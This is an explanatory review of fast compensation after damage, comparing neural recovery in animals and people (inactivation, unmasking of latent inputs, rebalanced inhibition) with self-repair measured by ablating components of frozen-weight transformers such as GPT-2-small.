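# Fast compensation after damage in brains and in frozen-weight transformers

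## What counts as compensation, and what can change in a frozen network?

Compensation is any response by the remaining parts of a network that reduces the effect of losing one part. In brains, the loss comes from a stroke, surgery or an experiment. In transformers, the kind of artificial neural network behind current language models, a researcher causes the loss by overwriting a component's output while the model runs. A damaged brain can change both the activity of its surviving neurons and the connections between them. A transformer's connections stay fixed during the test, yet removing one component often does less harm than that component's own contribution would suggest.

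Neuroscientists remove parts to find out what they do, and so do researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to reverse-engineer the computations inside trained networks. In a typical experiment on cortex, as *Heterogeneous side effects of cortical inactivation in behaving animals* describes it, researchers silence a population of neurons, observe an impairment, and conclude that the population has a causal role in the behaviour. Because networks can compensate, a part may be important even if the behaviour survives without it. Concluding that the part was unimportant assumes that everything else in the network carried on exactly as before, which is false when the network compensates.

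The frontal eye field, in the cortex, and the superior colliculus, in the midbrain, both connect directly to the brainstem circuitry that drives the eyes. Electrically stimulating either one triggers a saccade, a quick jump of the eye from one target to another. *Methods matter*, a primer on lesions and reversible interference in animals, reports that destroying one structure impairs saccades only temporarily, while destroying both causes lasting impairment. Someone who tested each structure separately, and waited for the animal to recover, would wrongly conclude that neither contributes to saccades.

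The same double error is possible in a language model. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, describe it in GPT-2-small. Given a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to someone, the model should continue with "Mary". Three attention heads, small components that copy information between places in the text, help write that name to the output. Removing all three shifts the model's margin for the right name over the wrong one by only 0.28, from a starting value of 2.57, because eight other heads compensate. Removing the eight along with the three does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects. Scoring components by removing them one at a time therefore underrates both the three heads, because others compensate for their loss, and the eight, because they do little until the three are gone.

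### Activity, homeostasis and learning

A neuron fires brief electrical pulses, and its firing rate is the number of pulses per second. Neurons act on one another through synapses. Excitatory input pushes the receiving cell towards its threshold for firing, and inhibitory input pushes it away. The size of the push depends on the strength of the synapse. The cell's response also depends on its excitability, which is how readily it fires for a given input.

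Firing rates can change while every synapse stays the same. Barrett, Denève and Machens (2016), in *Optimal compensation for neuron loss*, illustrate this with a model of two neurons that share an excitatory input and inhibit each other. Both fire at 150 pulses per second, and a downstream area adds the two rates to get 300. If one neuron dies, the inhibition it supplied disappears, so the survivor, with the same excitatory input and the same synapses, fires twice as fast and restores the sum to 300. Fast compensation is compensation through changed activity alone, and it takes milliseconds to seconds.

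Plasticity is lasting change in synapses or in a neuron's excitability. One form, homeostatic plasticity, returns a neuron's activity towards its normal level, usually slowly. *Models of Metaplasticity* puts the time constant of synaptic scaling, a well-known example, at around a day in cultured tissue, and the process takes two to three days in the visual cortex of living animals. How fast homeostatic plasticity can be is less settled. *Homeostatic role of heterosynaptic plasticity* counts scaling after four hours of complete inactivity as rapid, but Delvendahl, Kita and Müller (2019), in *Rapid and sustained homeostatic control of presynaptic exocytosis at a central synapse*, found synapses in the cerebellum that stabilized their transmission within minutes. A fair range for homeostatic adjustment as a whole is minutes to days.

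Learning changes synapses too, but through experience of a task. As an animal or a patient practises, successes and failures alter the connections that produce the behaviour. Recovery through learning takes days to months of practice, although a single synapse can change strength in minutes or even tens of seconds.

That last figure means that timing alone cannot always identify the mechanism. Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022), in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*, silenced much of the lateral intraparietal area, a region of parietal cortex, on one side of the brain in four monkeys. At first the animals chose targets on the opposite side too rarely. In most sessions this bias faded over a few hundred trials and had almost gone by the five-hundredth, although recordings showed that the neurons were still silent. In the three monkeys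 that received the silencing drug muscimol, the initial bias also weakened over successive sessions on different days. The experiment does not reveal the mechanism, and synapses have plenty of time to change over a few hundred trials. Fetsch, Odean and colleagues (2018) found faster compensation in *Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination*, where they used light to suppress small clusters of neurons in a motion-sensitive visual area. Suppression hardly affected the monkeys' choices when the moving stimulus, and the suppression with it, lasted longer than 350 milliseconds. At that speed, changed activity is a much more natural explanation than changed synapses. The same monkeys also showed a slower adjustment over tens of minutes, for which changed activity is not the more natural explanation.

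A frozen transformer avoids this ambiguity because any compensation in it is fast compensation. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine how strongly one part of the network affects another, and researchers leave them frozen during testing. A forward pass, one run of the model from input to output, doesn't alter the weights, so neither homeostatic adjustment nor learning can occur. The counterpart of plasticity would be further training, which somebody has to start deliberately. Nothing carries over between separate test runs either, so the model can't gradually recover as a monkey can over several days. The same prompt with the same damage produces the same internal activity on the thousandth run as on the first.

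### Lesions and temporary inactivation

A lesion destroys tissue for good. Temporary inactivation silences or weakens activity and then allows it to return. Slonina, Poole and Bizley (2022), in *What can we learn from inactivation studies?*, compare the main techniques:

- Drugs such as muscimol, which acts on receptors for the inhibitory transmitter GABA, take hold within minutes and can last from there up to several days.
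- Cooling the tissue reduces firing within several minutes, and firing takes up to an hour to recover.
- In chemogenetics, experimenters introduce a gene for an artificial receptor and later activate the receptor with a drug, for minutes to hours.
- In optogenetics, the gene codes for a light-sensitive protein, and a light source then controls the neurons to the millisecond.

The technique used to perturb a brain area determines which kinds of compensation have time to occur before anyone takes a measurement. By the time an animal has recovered from surgery and returned to its task, its neurons have changed their activity, homeostatic processes have run for days, and relearning may have begun. *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits* (Quintana, Bounds and colleagues, 2025) points out that recovery can mean either that the lesioned area was never directly involved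 in the task or that another area compensated for its loss. Reversible methods leave less time for compensation. *Combining brain perturbation and neuroimaging in non-human primates* notes that experimenters can measure a drug's effects on distant regions within minutes, before long-term reorganization can occur. Light leaves even less time, since an experimenter can use it to silence an area on randomly chosen trials and compare them with the trials in between.

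No matter how soon after damage we measure, we can't entirely exclude fast compensation, because it begins as soon as the activity of the remaining neurons can change. A frozen-weight transformer is interesting here because it has only this form of compensation, and we can inspect every number inside it.

### The running sum inside a transformer

A language model receives text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it produces a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit makes that token a more probable continuation. Most of what follows concerns the logit of the correct next token.

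Between input and output, each position in the text has a vector, a long list of numbers, which researchers call the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. It starts as the embedding, the vector that stands for the token itself. Every layer then reads from the stream, computes something, and adds the result back in. At any depth the stream is just the sum of the embedding and all the earlier outputs. In symbols, with z for the stream, a for the output of an attention layer and m for the output of an MLP layer, layer l does this:

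z(l) = z(l − 1) + a(l) + m(l)

An attention layer has several heads that work in parallel, and each adds its own output to the sum. Heads move information between positions, so a name early in a sentence can influence a prediction at the end. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer passes the vector at each position through a bank of artificial neurons and moves no information between positions. After the last layer, a final normalization divides the stream by a measure of its overall size. A fixed matrix, the unembedding, then converts the result into logits.

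Ablation means replacing a component's output with something else during the forward pass. Zero ablation replaces it with zeros, mean ablation with the component's average output over many inputs, and resample ablation with its output on another input. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) classes all three as total ablation, unlike partial methods such as adding random noise, which preserve some of the component's information about the current input. Resampling must be repeated because the result depends on which input supplies the replacement. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, drew replacements from 15 alternative prompts and still saw substantial variation between them. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, used zero ablation for their main experiments and checked that their conclusions held under mean ablation. This was a sensible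 precaution because each type of ablation can push the model into internal states that no normal input would produce.

Ablating a component of a transformer is very exact compared with injecting muscimol into a monkey's cortex. The researcher knows which component is gone and that none of its original output remains. In an ordinary ablation, however, the researcher does not control how later parts of the network respond.

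Parts of a model with fixed weights can still behave differently after damage, because the weights fix only the rule that turns input into output. A head in layer 20 applies its rule to whatever the residual stream contains when the computation gets there. If a researcher has ablated a head in layer 18, the stream contains something different, so the head in layer 20 may attend to another word, write a larger vector, or stop writing one. No part of the model needs to detect the damage for this to happen. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) describes the response of many later units with a linear formula, in which a constant coefficient multiplies the strength of the signal that the ablated part normally sends. The ablation changes the strength of the signal but not the coefficient.

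Within one forward pass, computation runs from earlier layers to later ones, so ablating layer 18 cannot alter layer 17. Cortical areas, however, send signals back as well as forward, so silencing one area may disturb the areas that supply its input.

### Measuring self-repair

Measuring compensation in a transformer requires two quantities, the direct effect and the total effect. A component's direct effect is what it adds to the output by itself, with all other components held at their normal values. Because the residual stream is a sum, researchers can compute this simply by multiplying the component's output vector by the correct token's row of the unembedding matrix and scaling the result by the normalization factor from the undamaged run. The total effect, which an ordinary ablation measures, is the change in the output when a researcher alters the component and lets everything after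 it respond.

If nothing later in the model responded, the two would agree. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the difference between them:

self-repair = (change in logit) − (change in direct effect)

Suppose a head has a direct effect of 0.5 on the correct token's logit. A researcher replaces the head's output with its output on unrelated text, which contributes almost nothing to that token, so the direct effect changes by about −0.5. If later components did not respond, the logit would also fall by 0.5, but it falls by only 0.2. Self-repair is therefore −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, the amount that later components restored. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) identifies repair in much the same way, as the gap between the measured output and a baseline in which nothing responds.

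The sign of the result needs careful interpretation. The second row below repeats the worked example, and the other rows use invented values to show the other possibilities.

| Direct effect before ablation | Change in logit | Self-repair | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | No net response |
| 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.3 | Partial compensation |
| 0.5 | +0.1 | 0.6 | Overcompensation: the logit ends higher than it began |
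| 0.5 | −0.8 | −0.3 | Damage spreads downstream |
| −0.5 | +0.2 | −0.3 | Partial compensation for a head that was lowering the correct logit |

The last two rows have the same self-repair but opposite meanings, so the figure can't be interpreted without the sign of the original direct effect. When the head was helping and self-repair is negative, Rushing and Nanda call the result "downstream breakage" and do not count it as repair. For most layers and prompts of the model they tested, McGrath and colleagues found that ablation showed a smaller effect than the direct measure, rather than the breakage one would naively expect. They had expected ablation to show at least as large an effect, because a head can both raise the correct logit itself and supply information that later components use, and ablating it should remove both contributions.

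Self-repair is also a net figure. Rushing and Nanda split it into the changes in direct effect of every later head and MLP layer, plus a remainder from the final normalization, and these terms can have opposite signs. A self-repair of 0.3 could be 0.3 of compensation with no breakage, or 0.9 of compensation with 0.6 of breakage. Self-repair can also be zero even when the later layers' direct effects have changed.

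The measure works best for components near the end of the model, which write to the output more or less directly. McGrath and colleagues found that ablating early layers had large total effects, although those layers had almost no direct effect. Subtracting a direct effect near zero leaves nearly the whole change in the logit, which mostly reflects how much the rest of the model depended on the missing layer. Some later component may still have partly compensated for the loss, but the formula cannot separate its contribution from the general damage.

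## Can a brain compensate at once, before any synapse changes?

In theory, a brain can compensate at once, provided its synapses already have suitable strengths when the damage occurs. Evidence from living brains is harder to get, because most experiments leave enough time for synapses to change between the damage and the measurement.

The most detailed theory, by Barrett and colleagues, is the source of the two-neuron model in which the survivor doubles its firing rate. They assume that a group of neurons represents a signal, such as eye position or wind direction, and that a downstream area recovers the signal by adding up the neurons' firing rates, each multiplied by a fixed weight. When a neuron dies, the sum falls short. The downstream area could correct this by giving the surviving neurons more weight, but that would require synapses to change. The theory concerns another solution,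 in which the survivors fire more and the downstream area keeps using the same weights.

### A worked example with four neurons

A good set of firing rates represents the signal accurately without too much firing. Barrett and colleagues combine the two aims in a loss function, a single number that is lower when the rates are better:

E = (x − x̂)² + β(r₁² + r₂² + … )

Here x is the signal, x̂ is the readout, each r is one neuron's firing rate, and β sets the weight of activity relative to accuracy. Because the penalty on activity squares each rate, it is lower when the same total firing is spread across more neurons. The squared rates sum to 50 for two neurons firing at 5, compared with 100 for one neuron firing at 10.

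Suppose x is 10, β is 1, and the readout is the sum of four identical neurons' rates. The best solution gives them all the same rate r, so E = (10 − 4r)² + 4r². E is lowest when 10 − 4r = r, which gives r = 2 and a readout of 8. The readout stays below 10 because raising the rates further would increase the activity term, 4r², by more than it reduced the squared error.

| State of the network | Rate of each neuron | Readout | Squared error | Activity cost | E |
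|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four neurons | 2 | 8 | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| Three neurons, rates unchanged | 2 | 6 | 16 | 12 | 28 |
| Three neurons, rates readjusted | 2.5 | 7.5 | 6.25 | 18.75 | 25 |

If one neuron dies and the others keep firing at the same rate, the readout drops from 8 to 6. The best rate for the three survivors is 2.5, which raises the readout to 7.5. Compensation thus restores 1.5 of the 2 units lost, or three quarters. For N identical neurons, the restored fraction is (N − 1)/(N − 1 + β), which grows with N and shrinks as the penalty on activity, β, increases. Ten neurons with the same β would restore nine tenths. The two-neuron model restored everything because its β was close to zero.

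At the minimum, with β = 1, every neuron's rate equals the signal minus the summed rates of the whole group. A circuit can implement that rule without its neurons calculating the minimum, if each neuron receives excitation in proportion to the signal and inhibition in proportion to the group's total firing. In the intact network, each neuron receives 10 units of excitation and 8 of inhibition, and it fires at 2. When one neuron dies, inhibition immediately falls to 6. The survivors now have a net drive of 4 but are still firing at 2, so they speed up. This makes them inhibit one another more, and they settle at 2.5, where their rate equals excitation of 10 minus inhibition of 7.5.

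Barrett and colleagues apply the same idea to neurons that fire separate pulses, called spikes. In their model, a neuron fires only if the spike would lower E. They derive the strength of every connection from this rule, and the connection between two neurons depends only on those two neurons' readout weights. Deleting a third neuron therefore leaves the remaining connections at exactly the strengths the smaller network needs.

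This kind of network is tightly balanced, meaning that inhibition closely follows excitation in every neuron from moment to moment. Networks with separate excitatory and inhibitory cells, as in cortex, can also keep this balance. In a simulation with 80 excitatory and 20 inhibitory neurons, Barrett and colleagues deleted three quarters of the excitatory cells and later three quarters of the inhibitory ones. The readout still followed a changing signal, using the same weights throughout. After the first deletion, the inhibitory cells received less excitation and so inhibited the surviving excitatory cells less.

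In the undamaged model, a neuron often falls silent because it isn't needed for the current signal, and the remaining neurons then respond more steeply to further changes in the signal. A neuron's death affects them in the same way, except that the silence is permanent, so the model needs no special response to injury.

### When the remaining neurons cannot compensate

Compensation fails when no combination of the surviving neurons' rates can produce the missing part of the signal. Barrett and colleagues call this limit the recovery boundary. They illustrate it with a network of 32 neurons that represents two signals, each varying between positive and negative values. The network compensated for the loss of a quarter of its neurons. They then deleted half, chosen so that none of the survivors could push the first readout below zero. Because firing rates can't be negative, neurons that push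 the readout up couldn't replace those that had pushed it down, and the network could no longer represent negative values of the first signal. Positive values of that signal and the whole of the second signal were almost unaffected.

A network's tolerance for loss depends on which neurons die. The same network withstood the random loss of 70–80% of its neurons, because the survivors still covered every direction. That figure assumes the survivors can fire as fast as necessary. With a ceiling of 80 spikes per second, the network withstood the loss of only 40–50%. But if a network has only four neurons, each covering a separate quarter of the signal space, and one dies, the other three can't improve the readout, and their rates don't change.

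A network can compensate for uneven damage to excitation and inhibition. In the simulation, it still did so after losing three quarters of its excitatory cells and no inhibitory ones, and it failed only when it lost all of either population. Compensation fails when the surviving neurons can no longer bring excitation and inhibition back into balance. A neuron can cancel surplus excitation by firing, but it can't cancel surplus inhibition, because its firing rate can't fall below zero.

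A network can compensate for dead neurons even when no surviving neuron has a closely similar role. Barrett and colleagues studied a 288-neuron model of the primary visual cortex, trained to represent small patches of natural images, in which no two neurons had closely similar roles. They removed all the neurons that preferred vertical edges. With the other neurons' firing rates held fixed, the vertical parts of the image degraded badly. Once the rates could readjust, many neurons changed a little and together recovered the image. Such a network can also recruit neurons that were almost silent before the damage, because their contribution did not outweigh the penalty on firing while a better-suited neuron was alive. A neuron's activity in the intact network is therefore a poor guide to how much it can contribute after damage. Similarly, eight attention heads in GPT-2-small did little until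 three others were removed.

### How well the theory fits existing recordings

The theory predicts that surviving neurons will fire more, on average, in response to the stimuli that used to drive the lost neurons. Barrett and colleagues compared this with older experiments on cats, in which researchers silenced small sites in the visual cortex and recorded from cells nearby. Many unsilenced cells fired more to the silenced cells' preferred direction of movement, but some cells with similar preferences fired less. The 288-neuron model did not reproduce this decrease, though a few neurons in a larger, 500-neuron version showed it.

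They also considered two simpler systems. In goldfish, drugs that silenced the left half of the circuit that holds the eyes steady disrupted gaze positions to the left but not to the right. In the cockroach's wind-sensing system, killing one neuron left the firing of the others unchanged, as the theory predicts for a circuit with no redundancy. Neither result is strong evidence for compensation. The goldfish data would look much the same if each half of the circuit handled only its own side, and the cockroach neurons behaved as they would if they couldn't compensate.

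The cat recordings are more informative, but they don't show whether compensation is immediate, because silencing drugs act slowly enough for synapses to change before anyone measures the result. Barrett and colleagues predict compensation faster than the interval between spikes, but they knew of no experiment that had measured its speed directly.

### Rebalancing first and plasticity afterwards

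Even if activity changes first, synapses will change later, and the two stages should look different. Brendel, Bourdoukan and colleagues (2020) simulated both stages in *Learning to represent signals spike by spike*, using a network of 80 excitatory and 40 inhibitory neurons. After the network had learned to represent two signals, they deleted the excitatory neurons that responded to one range of directions.

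With every connection frozen, the loss of inhibition changed the remaining neurons' responses at once. Their firing rates increased, and their tuning widened and shifted towards the missing directions. The network could still represent those directions, but only with very high firing rates. Judged by its readout alone, the network would seem largely recovered, but recordings of the neurons would show the extra firing.

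Brendel and colleagues then let the connections learn for 1,000 seconds of simulated time. Changes in the recurrent connections, which link neurons within the network, restored the precise balance of excitation and inhibition and reduced firing in the overactive cells. Changes in the feedforward connections, which bring in the signals, spread the neurons' preferred directions evenly again. Recurrent learning alone recovered most of the lost efficiency. Feedforward learning alone made things worse, because it raised firing rates without restoring the balance, and the readout became less precise.

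From this, Brendel and colleagues predict that a real circuit will rebalance instantly, recover part of its efficiency over minutes to hours, and restore its tuning over days or weeks. The later timescales are predictions, not measurements. An experiment could tell the stages apart by recording firing rates, because fast compensation should come with raised firing in particular cells, and the excess should shrink as plasticity sets in. Recovered performance alone could result from either fast compensation or plasticity.

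### Recovery within a single trial

The best way to exclude learning is to damage a circuit and measure its recovery before the animal finishes the task. Researchers have done this in mice by briefly silencing one side of the anterior lateral motor cortex, a premotor area in both hemispheres that stores a planned movement before it is made. The activity that predicts the animal's choice returns after the silencing, and earlier work had established that input from the other side helps restore it.

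In *Modularity and robustness of frontal cortical networks*, Chen, Kang and colleagues (2021) recorded from both hemispheres at once to find out how the brain compensates so quickly. A mouse felt a pole with its whiskers, waited 1.7 seconds, and then licked left or right depending on where the pole had been. During the wait, many neurons fired at different rates before left and right licks. The size of this difference, called selectivity, measures how strongly the neurons represent the choice. On some trials, the researchers used light to silence one hemisphere for part of the wait.

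By the end of the wait, average selectivity had climbed back to 2.24 spikes per second, a little over three quarters of the 2.87 on normal trials. The mice chose correctly on 77.3% of the silenced trials and 83.9% of the normal ones. These averages come from 79 sessions with 27 mice. When the researchers silenced both hemispheres early in the wait, selectivity disappeared on both sides.

The averages do not show how much the animals differed. In some mice, each hemisphere kept its selectivity while the other was silenced. In others, silencing the left hemisphere abolished selectivity in the right, but silencing the right hardly affected the left. Recovery was strong in the first group. In the second, selectivity did not recover after the left hemisphere was silenced, because by then neither hemisphere held the choice. Recovery required both hemispheres to carry the same information in normal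 conditions and to be independent enough for one to keep it when the other lost it.

The imbalance depended on the task. The pole usually touched the right whiskers, which send their signals mainly to the left hemisphere. When Chen and colleagues trained other mice with the pole on the left, the right hemisphere became dominant. Training had evidently affected how well each mouse's brain could compensate, even though the compensation took less than two seconds.

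Independence creates a puzzle, because a silenced hemisphere can only get the choice back if it listens to the other one. To see how both could be true, Chen and colleagues fitted a simple equation to trials without any silencing:

next activity = a × own activity + g × activity of the other hemisphere

Activity in this equation is a single number that measures how strongly a hemisphere's neurons favour one choice. The coefficient g, the influence of the other side, could take one value when a hemisphere strongly favoured a choice and another when it did not. The method did not force these values to differ, but they did in nearly every session. A hemisphere was largely insensitive to the other side when it strongly favoured a choice, and easily swayed when it did not. During silencing, the intact hemisphere usually favours a choice strongly, so the damage doesn't spread to it. The silenced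 hemisphere emerges without a strong preference, so the intact one can restore it. Chen and colleagues confirmed part of this directly by silencing one side late in the wait, which disturbed the other side more on trials where that other side's selectivity was weak.

Influence can shift without any change in synapses. Chen and colleagues also trained artificial recurrent networks, in which activity circulates through connections that stay fixed after training. Each network had two halves that represented the hemispheres. Some of these networks were robust to silencing that they had never encountered in training, and their halves showed the same shift in influence. Within each half, activity reinforced itself once it favoured a choice, so outside input had less effect. The networks became robust only if the links between the halves started out weaker than the links within them, training left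 the links between the halves unchanged, and the units responded nonlinearly to their input.

This experiment comes closest to a test of fast compensation among those on living brains discussed here. The mouse receives no reward until after the recovery, so the recovery can't come from learning the outcome of that trial. Individual synapses could still change very rapidly, but the results can be explained without such changes. However, the mice went through many trials with silencing, and learning from earlier ones could have prepared their brains for later ones.

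The result gives less support to the specific mechanism Barrett and colleagues propose. In their model, neurons in the damaged circuit fire more because a neighbour no longer inhibits them. In the mice, an intact hemisphere kept a copy of the choice and returned it to the other hemisphere once that hemisphere was working again. Restoring information to an area after a temporary interruption is a different problem from compensating for the area's permanent loss.

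Compensation can also be hard to distinguish from redundancy. *The role of forelimb motor cortex areas in goal directed action* reports that silencing both of two other motor areas in mice impaired performance more than silencing either one alone, even with weaker light. When only one was silenced, the remaining area may have responded to the loss of its partner, or each area may have been sufficient all along and the remaining one carried on as usual. Behaviour alone can't distinguish these possibilities, so showing compensation takes a recording of the remaining area doing something different.

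### Faster and slower recovery in the same monkeys

A second test within a trial comes from Fetsch and colleagues, who used light to suppress neurons in the motion area MT. Two monkeys judged whether a cloud of dots was moving left or right overall, and the suppressed neurons shared a preferred direction. On short trials, suppression biased choices as much as a change of 4.7 percentage points in coherence, the percentage of dots that move together, against the neurons' preferred direction. On trials longer than about 350 milliseconds, the bias was equivalent to a change of only 0.6 points. The monkeys could also decline to choose and take a small, certain reward, and this measure of their confidence showed the same pattern.

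Short and long trials came in random order, so gradual learning over the session would have affected both alike. The light also suppressed the neurons about equally in both. Neither gradual learning nor weaker suppression can therefore explain the difference between them, and the cause is unclear. The first 300 milliseconds of a long trial are identical to a short one, and the monkey cannot predict when the dots will vanish. So whatever removed the bias must have acted on evidence that was already distorted, or made later evidence outweigh it. The effect of duration was statistically clear for confidence but only marginal for choice.

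The slower recovery in the same monkeys is easier to measure but harder to interpret, because there was ample time for plasticity. Across the ten longest sessions, suppression shifted choices by 3.5 points of coherence during the first 500 trials and by 0.7 points afterwards. The light reduced firing more on the later trials (40%) than on the earlier ones (28%), so something downstream of the suppressed neurons had adjusted.

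The same ambiguity affects Jeurissen and colleagues' study of the lateral intraparietal area, in which a bias in monkeys' choices faded over roughly half an hour while the area remained silent. Two monkeys judged the direction of moving dots, two judged which of two targets had appeared first, and all four answered with an eye movement. Shortly after inactivation, they were right on about 60% of trials when the correct target was on the side opposite the silenced area, and on 80–100% when it was on the same side.

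Two results suggest that learning contributed to the recovery. At the end of the experiment, the researchers offered two of the monkeys a choice between a treat on the left and one on the right. Both still strongly preferred the treat on the same side as the inactivation, although their bias in the trained task had faded. A general rebalancing of activity should have reduced both biases, whereas learning from hundreds of rewarded and unrewarded trials would help mainly with the practised task. In the monkeys that received muscimol, the initial bias also weakened from session to session. The drug wore off between sessions, so a change in activity alone could not have carried the benefit over.

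Jeurissen and colleagues suggest that downstream areas may switch to other sources of the same information, and that rapid plasticity makes the switch possible. These sources might be surviving neurons in the inactivated area, its counterpart in the other hemisphere, or other regions with similar responses. Their experiment also helps explain why two earlier studies found little or no bias after inactivating the same area. Those studies silenced about two thirds as much tissue, which would have left more neurons to compensate.

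### The opposite hemisphere in people

Transcranial magnetic stimulation can disturb a small part of a person's cortex through the skull. In *Functionally specific reorganization in human premotor cortex*, O'Shea and colleagues (2007) applied repeated pulses to the left dorsal premotor cortex, which has the leading role in selecting actions. Brain scans afterwards showed more activity in the corresponding area on the right while participants selected an action, even when the stimulation had not impaired their performance. When the researchers then stimulated the right side as well, performance got worse.

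Extra activity after damage might be useless or even harmful, so finding a new deficit after disrupting it is good evidence that the right hemisphere had been helping. A takeover by the other side is also anatomically plausible. *Rapid and Bihemispheric Reorganization of Neuronal Activity in Premotor Cortex* notes that many neurons in the neighbouring ventral premotor cortex respond to the location or shape of a target, largely regardless of which hand will reach for it. It also notes that most evidence for reorganization across both hemispheres comes from imaging that measures metabolism, an indirect measure of neural activity.

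The human experiment, though, is weaker evidence for fast compensation than the one in mice. The stimulation and scanning took many minutes. Repeated magnetic pulses also have after-effects that probably depend on changes at synapses, so disturbing the left hemisphere this way may itself have changed synapses. The right hemisphere could have responded through existing connections as soon as the left one faltered, but the experiment was too slow to show whether it did.

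## Why does cortex answer to new inputs minutes after losing its own?

A neuron in the primary somatosensory cortex, the first cortical area to process touch, fires when a particular patch of skin, called its receptive field, is touched. When an animal loses a finger, or an anaesthetic numbs it, neurons with receptive fields on that finger lose their main input but are otherwise unharmed. In many experiments, these neurons begin to respond to touches on neighbouring skin within minutes. New nerve fibres can't grow that quickly, so the connections behind these responses must have existed already.

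A latent input is an existing connection whose influence is normally hidden. Unmasking is the appearance of that influence when whatever hid it is removed. Calford and Tweedale, in *Acute changes in cutaneous receptive fields in primary somatosensory cortex*, attribute latent inputs to the branching of sensory fibres on their way to the cortex. The fibres branch so widely that each spot in the cortex receives connections from a far larger area of skin than its neurons respond to. Inhibition keeps the extra input below the threshold for firing. According to the review *The reactivation of somatosensory cortex and behavioral recovery after sensory loss*, sensory input excites the inhibitory neurons. Losing the main input therefore weakens the inhibition, and the latent input can then make the neurons fire.

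Losing inhibition can be enough to make a neuron respond to a new input, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a neuron fires when its excitation exceeds its inhibition by at least 10 units. Touching the thumb supplies 20 units of excitation, and touching the wrist supplies 12. Even when nothing touches the thumb, background activity in its nerve drives inhibitory neurons that supply 6 units of inhibition. The neuron therefore fires to the thumb (20 − 6 = 14) but not to the wrist (12 − 6 = 6). Cutting the thumb's nerve removes the inhibition, so the neuron now fires to the wrist (12 − 0 = 12), even though every remaining synapse is as strong as before. The example depends on the background activity, because inhibition that arose only during a touch on the thumb would already be absent during a touch on the wrist, and losing it would not change the neuron's response to the wrist.

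Lost inhibition also drives compensation in the balanced networks of Barrett and colleagues, but there the surviving neurons restore the signal that the dead neuron helped to carry. In cortex that has lost its inputs, a neuron starts to carry a different signal, which may or may not be useful.

### Amputation and local anaesthesia

Flying foxes are large bats with a single exposed digit on each forelimb. Calford and Tweedale (1988), in *Immediate and chronic changes in responses of somatosensory cortex in adult flying-fox*, amputated this digit and tracked the responses of the cortex that had received its input. Neurons there immediately responded to touch on adjoining parts of the digit, hand, arm and wing. Over the following week, their enlarged receptive fields shrank until they covered only the skin around the wound. Calford and Tweedale interpreted the expansion as a loss of inhibition,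 and suggested that the fields shrank as the inhibitory balance returned. If other inputs had gradually taken over the vacant cortex, the fields would have grown over the week.

In later work on flying foxes, Calford and Tweedale compared amputation with local anaesthesia. Both enlarged the receptive fields at first. The numbed skin became responsive again after 10–30 minutes, and the enlarged fields shrank shortly afterwards. Calford and Tweedale concluded that the cause was probably "a mechanistic rather than a plastic change". The reversal doesn't rule out plasticity, since some synaptic changes also fade within minutes, but plasticity isn't needed to explain an effect that appears when input is lost and disappears when it returns.

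The effect occurs in rats and macaques as well as bats. Byrne and Calford (1991), in *Short-term expansion of receptive fields in rat primary somatosensory cortex*, amputated or anaesthetized toes on the hind paws of 29 rats. In 22 of them, receptive fields expanded within five minutes. Calford and Tweedale (1991), in *Immediate expansion of receptive fields of neurons in area 3b*, found that new fields in macaques extended from the wound, often onto adjacent fingers.

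Results in raccoons were more mixed, because a neuron that has lost its main input may respond to touch on neighbouring skin by firing less. Turnbull and Rasmusson, in *Acute effects of total or partial digit denervation on raccoon somatosensory cortex*, recorded during the first 16 hours after cutting the nerves of a digit. When they had cut all four nerves, about half of their electrode penetrations in the affected cortex showed inhibitory responses to neighbouring skin. Pressing the skin suppressed the neurons' spontaneous firing, or the neurons responded strongly only when the pressure ended.

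Sensory loss can also affect cortex that has kept all its input. Humanes-Valera, Aguilar and Foffani (2013), in *Reorganization of the Intact Somatosensory Cortex Immediately after Spinal Cord Injury*, cut the spinal cords of anaesthetized rats at chest level, which removed input from the hind paws but not the forepaws. The forepaw area immediately responded more strongly to forepaw stimulation. This increase correlated with a similar one in the deprived hind-paw area, which suggests a common cause.

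### Blind spots and blocked inhibition

A visual neuron's receptive field is the patch of retina, or the matching part of the scene, that it responds to. In 1992 Charles Gilbert and Torsten Wiesel destroyed small corresponding patches of both retinas in macaque monkeys and recorded from the same places in the visual cortex before and after. Within minutes, receptive fields near the edge of the blind patch grew much larger. Neurons with fields deeper inside the patch fell silent and regained responses only over the following months, so immediate unmasking was limited to neurons whose fields lay close to intact retina.

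The same year, Mark Pettet and Gilbert produced a similar expansion in cats without causing any damage. They created an artificial blind spot by leaving a neuron's receptive field blank and surrounding it with a moving pattern. After some minutes, the field had grown several times larger, and stimulating its centre made it shrink again. In *Spatial integration and cortical dynamics*, Gilbert, Das and colleagues attribute such short-term changes to existing connections becoming more or less effective, and long-term changes to new growth. "More effective" loosely covers both a release from inhibition and a rapid strengthening of synapses.

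In 1995, Gregory DeAngelis and colleagues disputed that the receptive fields had expanded at all. They repeated the artificial blind spot experiment in cats and argued that the neurons had only become more responsive, while the structure of their receptive fields stayed the same. Such a change in gain can look like growth. Suppose a neuron fires 20 spikes to a stimulus at the centre of its field and 4 to one at the edge, and the experimenter counts anything above 5 as part of the field. Multiplying every response by 1.5 raises the edge response to 6, so the measured field expands, although the edge stimulus is still one fifth as effective as the central one.

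This objection applies best to artificial blind spots, because the original receptive field can still be measured. After an amputation, that field is gone, and a neuron that responds to touch on the wrist for the first time has clearly gained a response. Even then, higher gain could have raised a weak input above the firing threshold, and a map of receptive fields would look the same whether the cause was higher gain or less inhibition.

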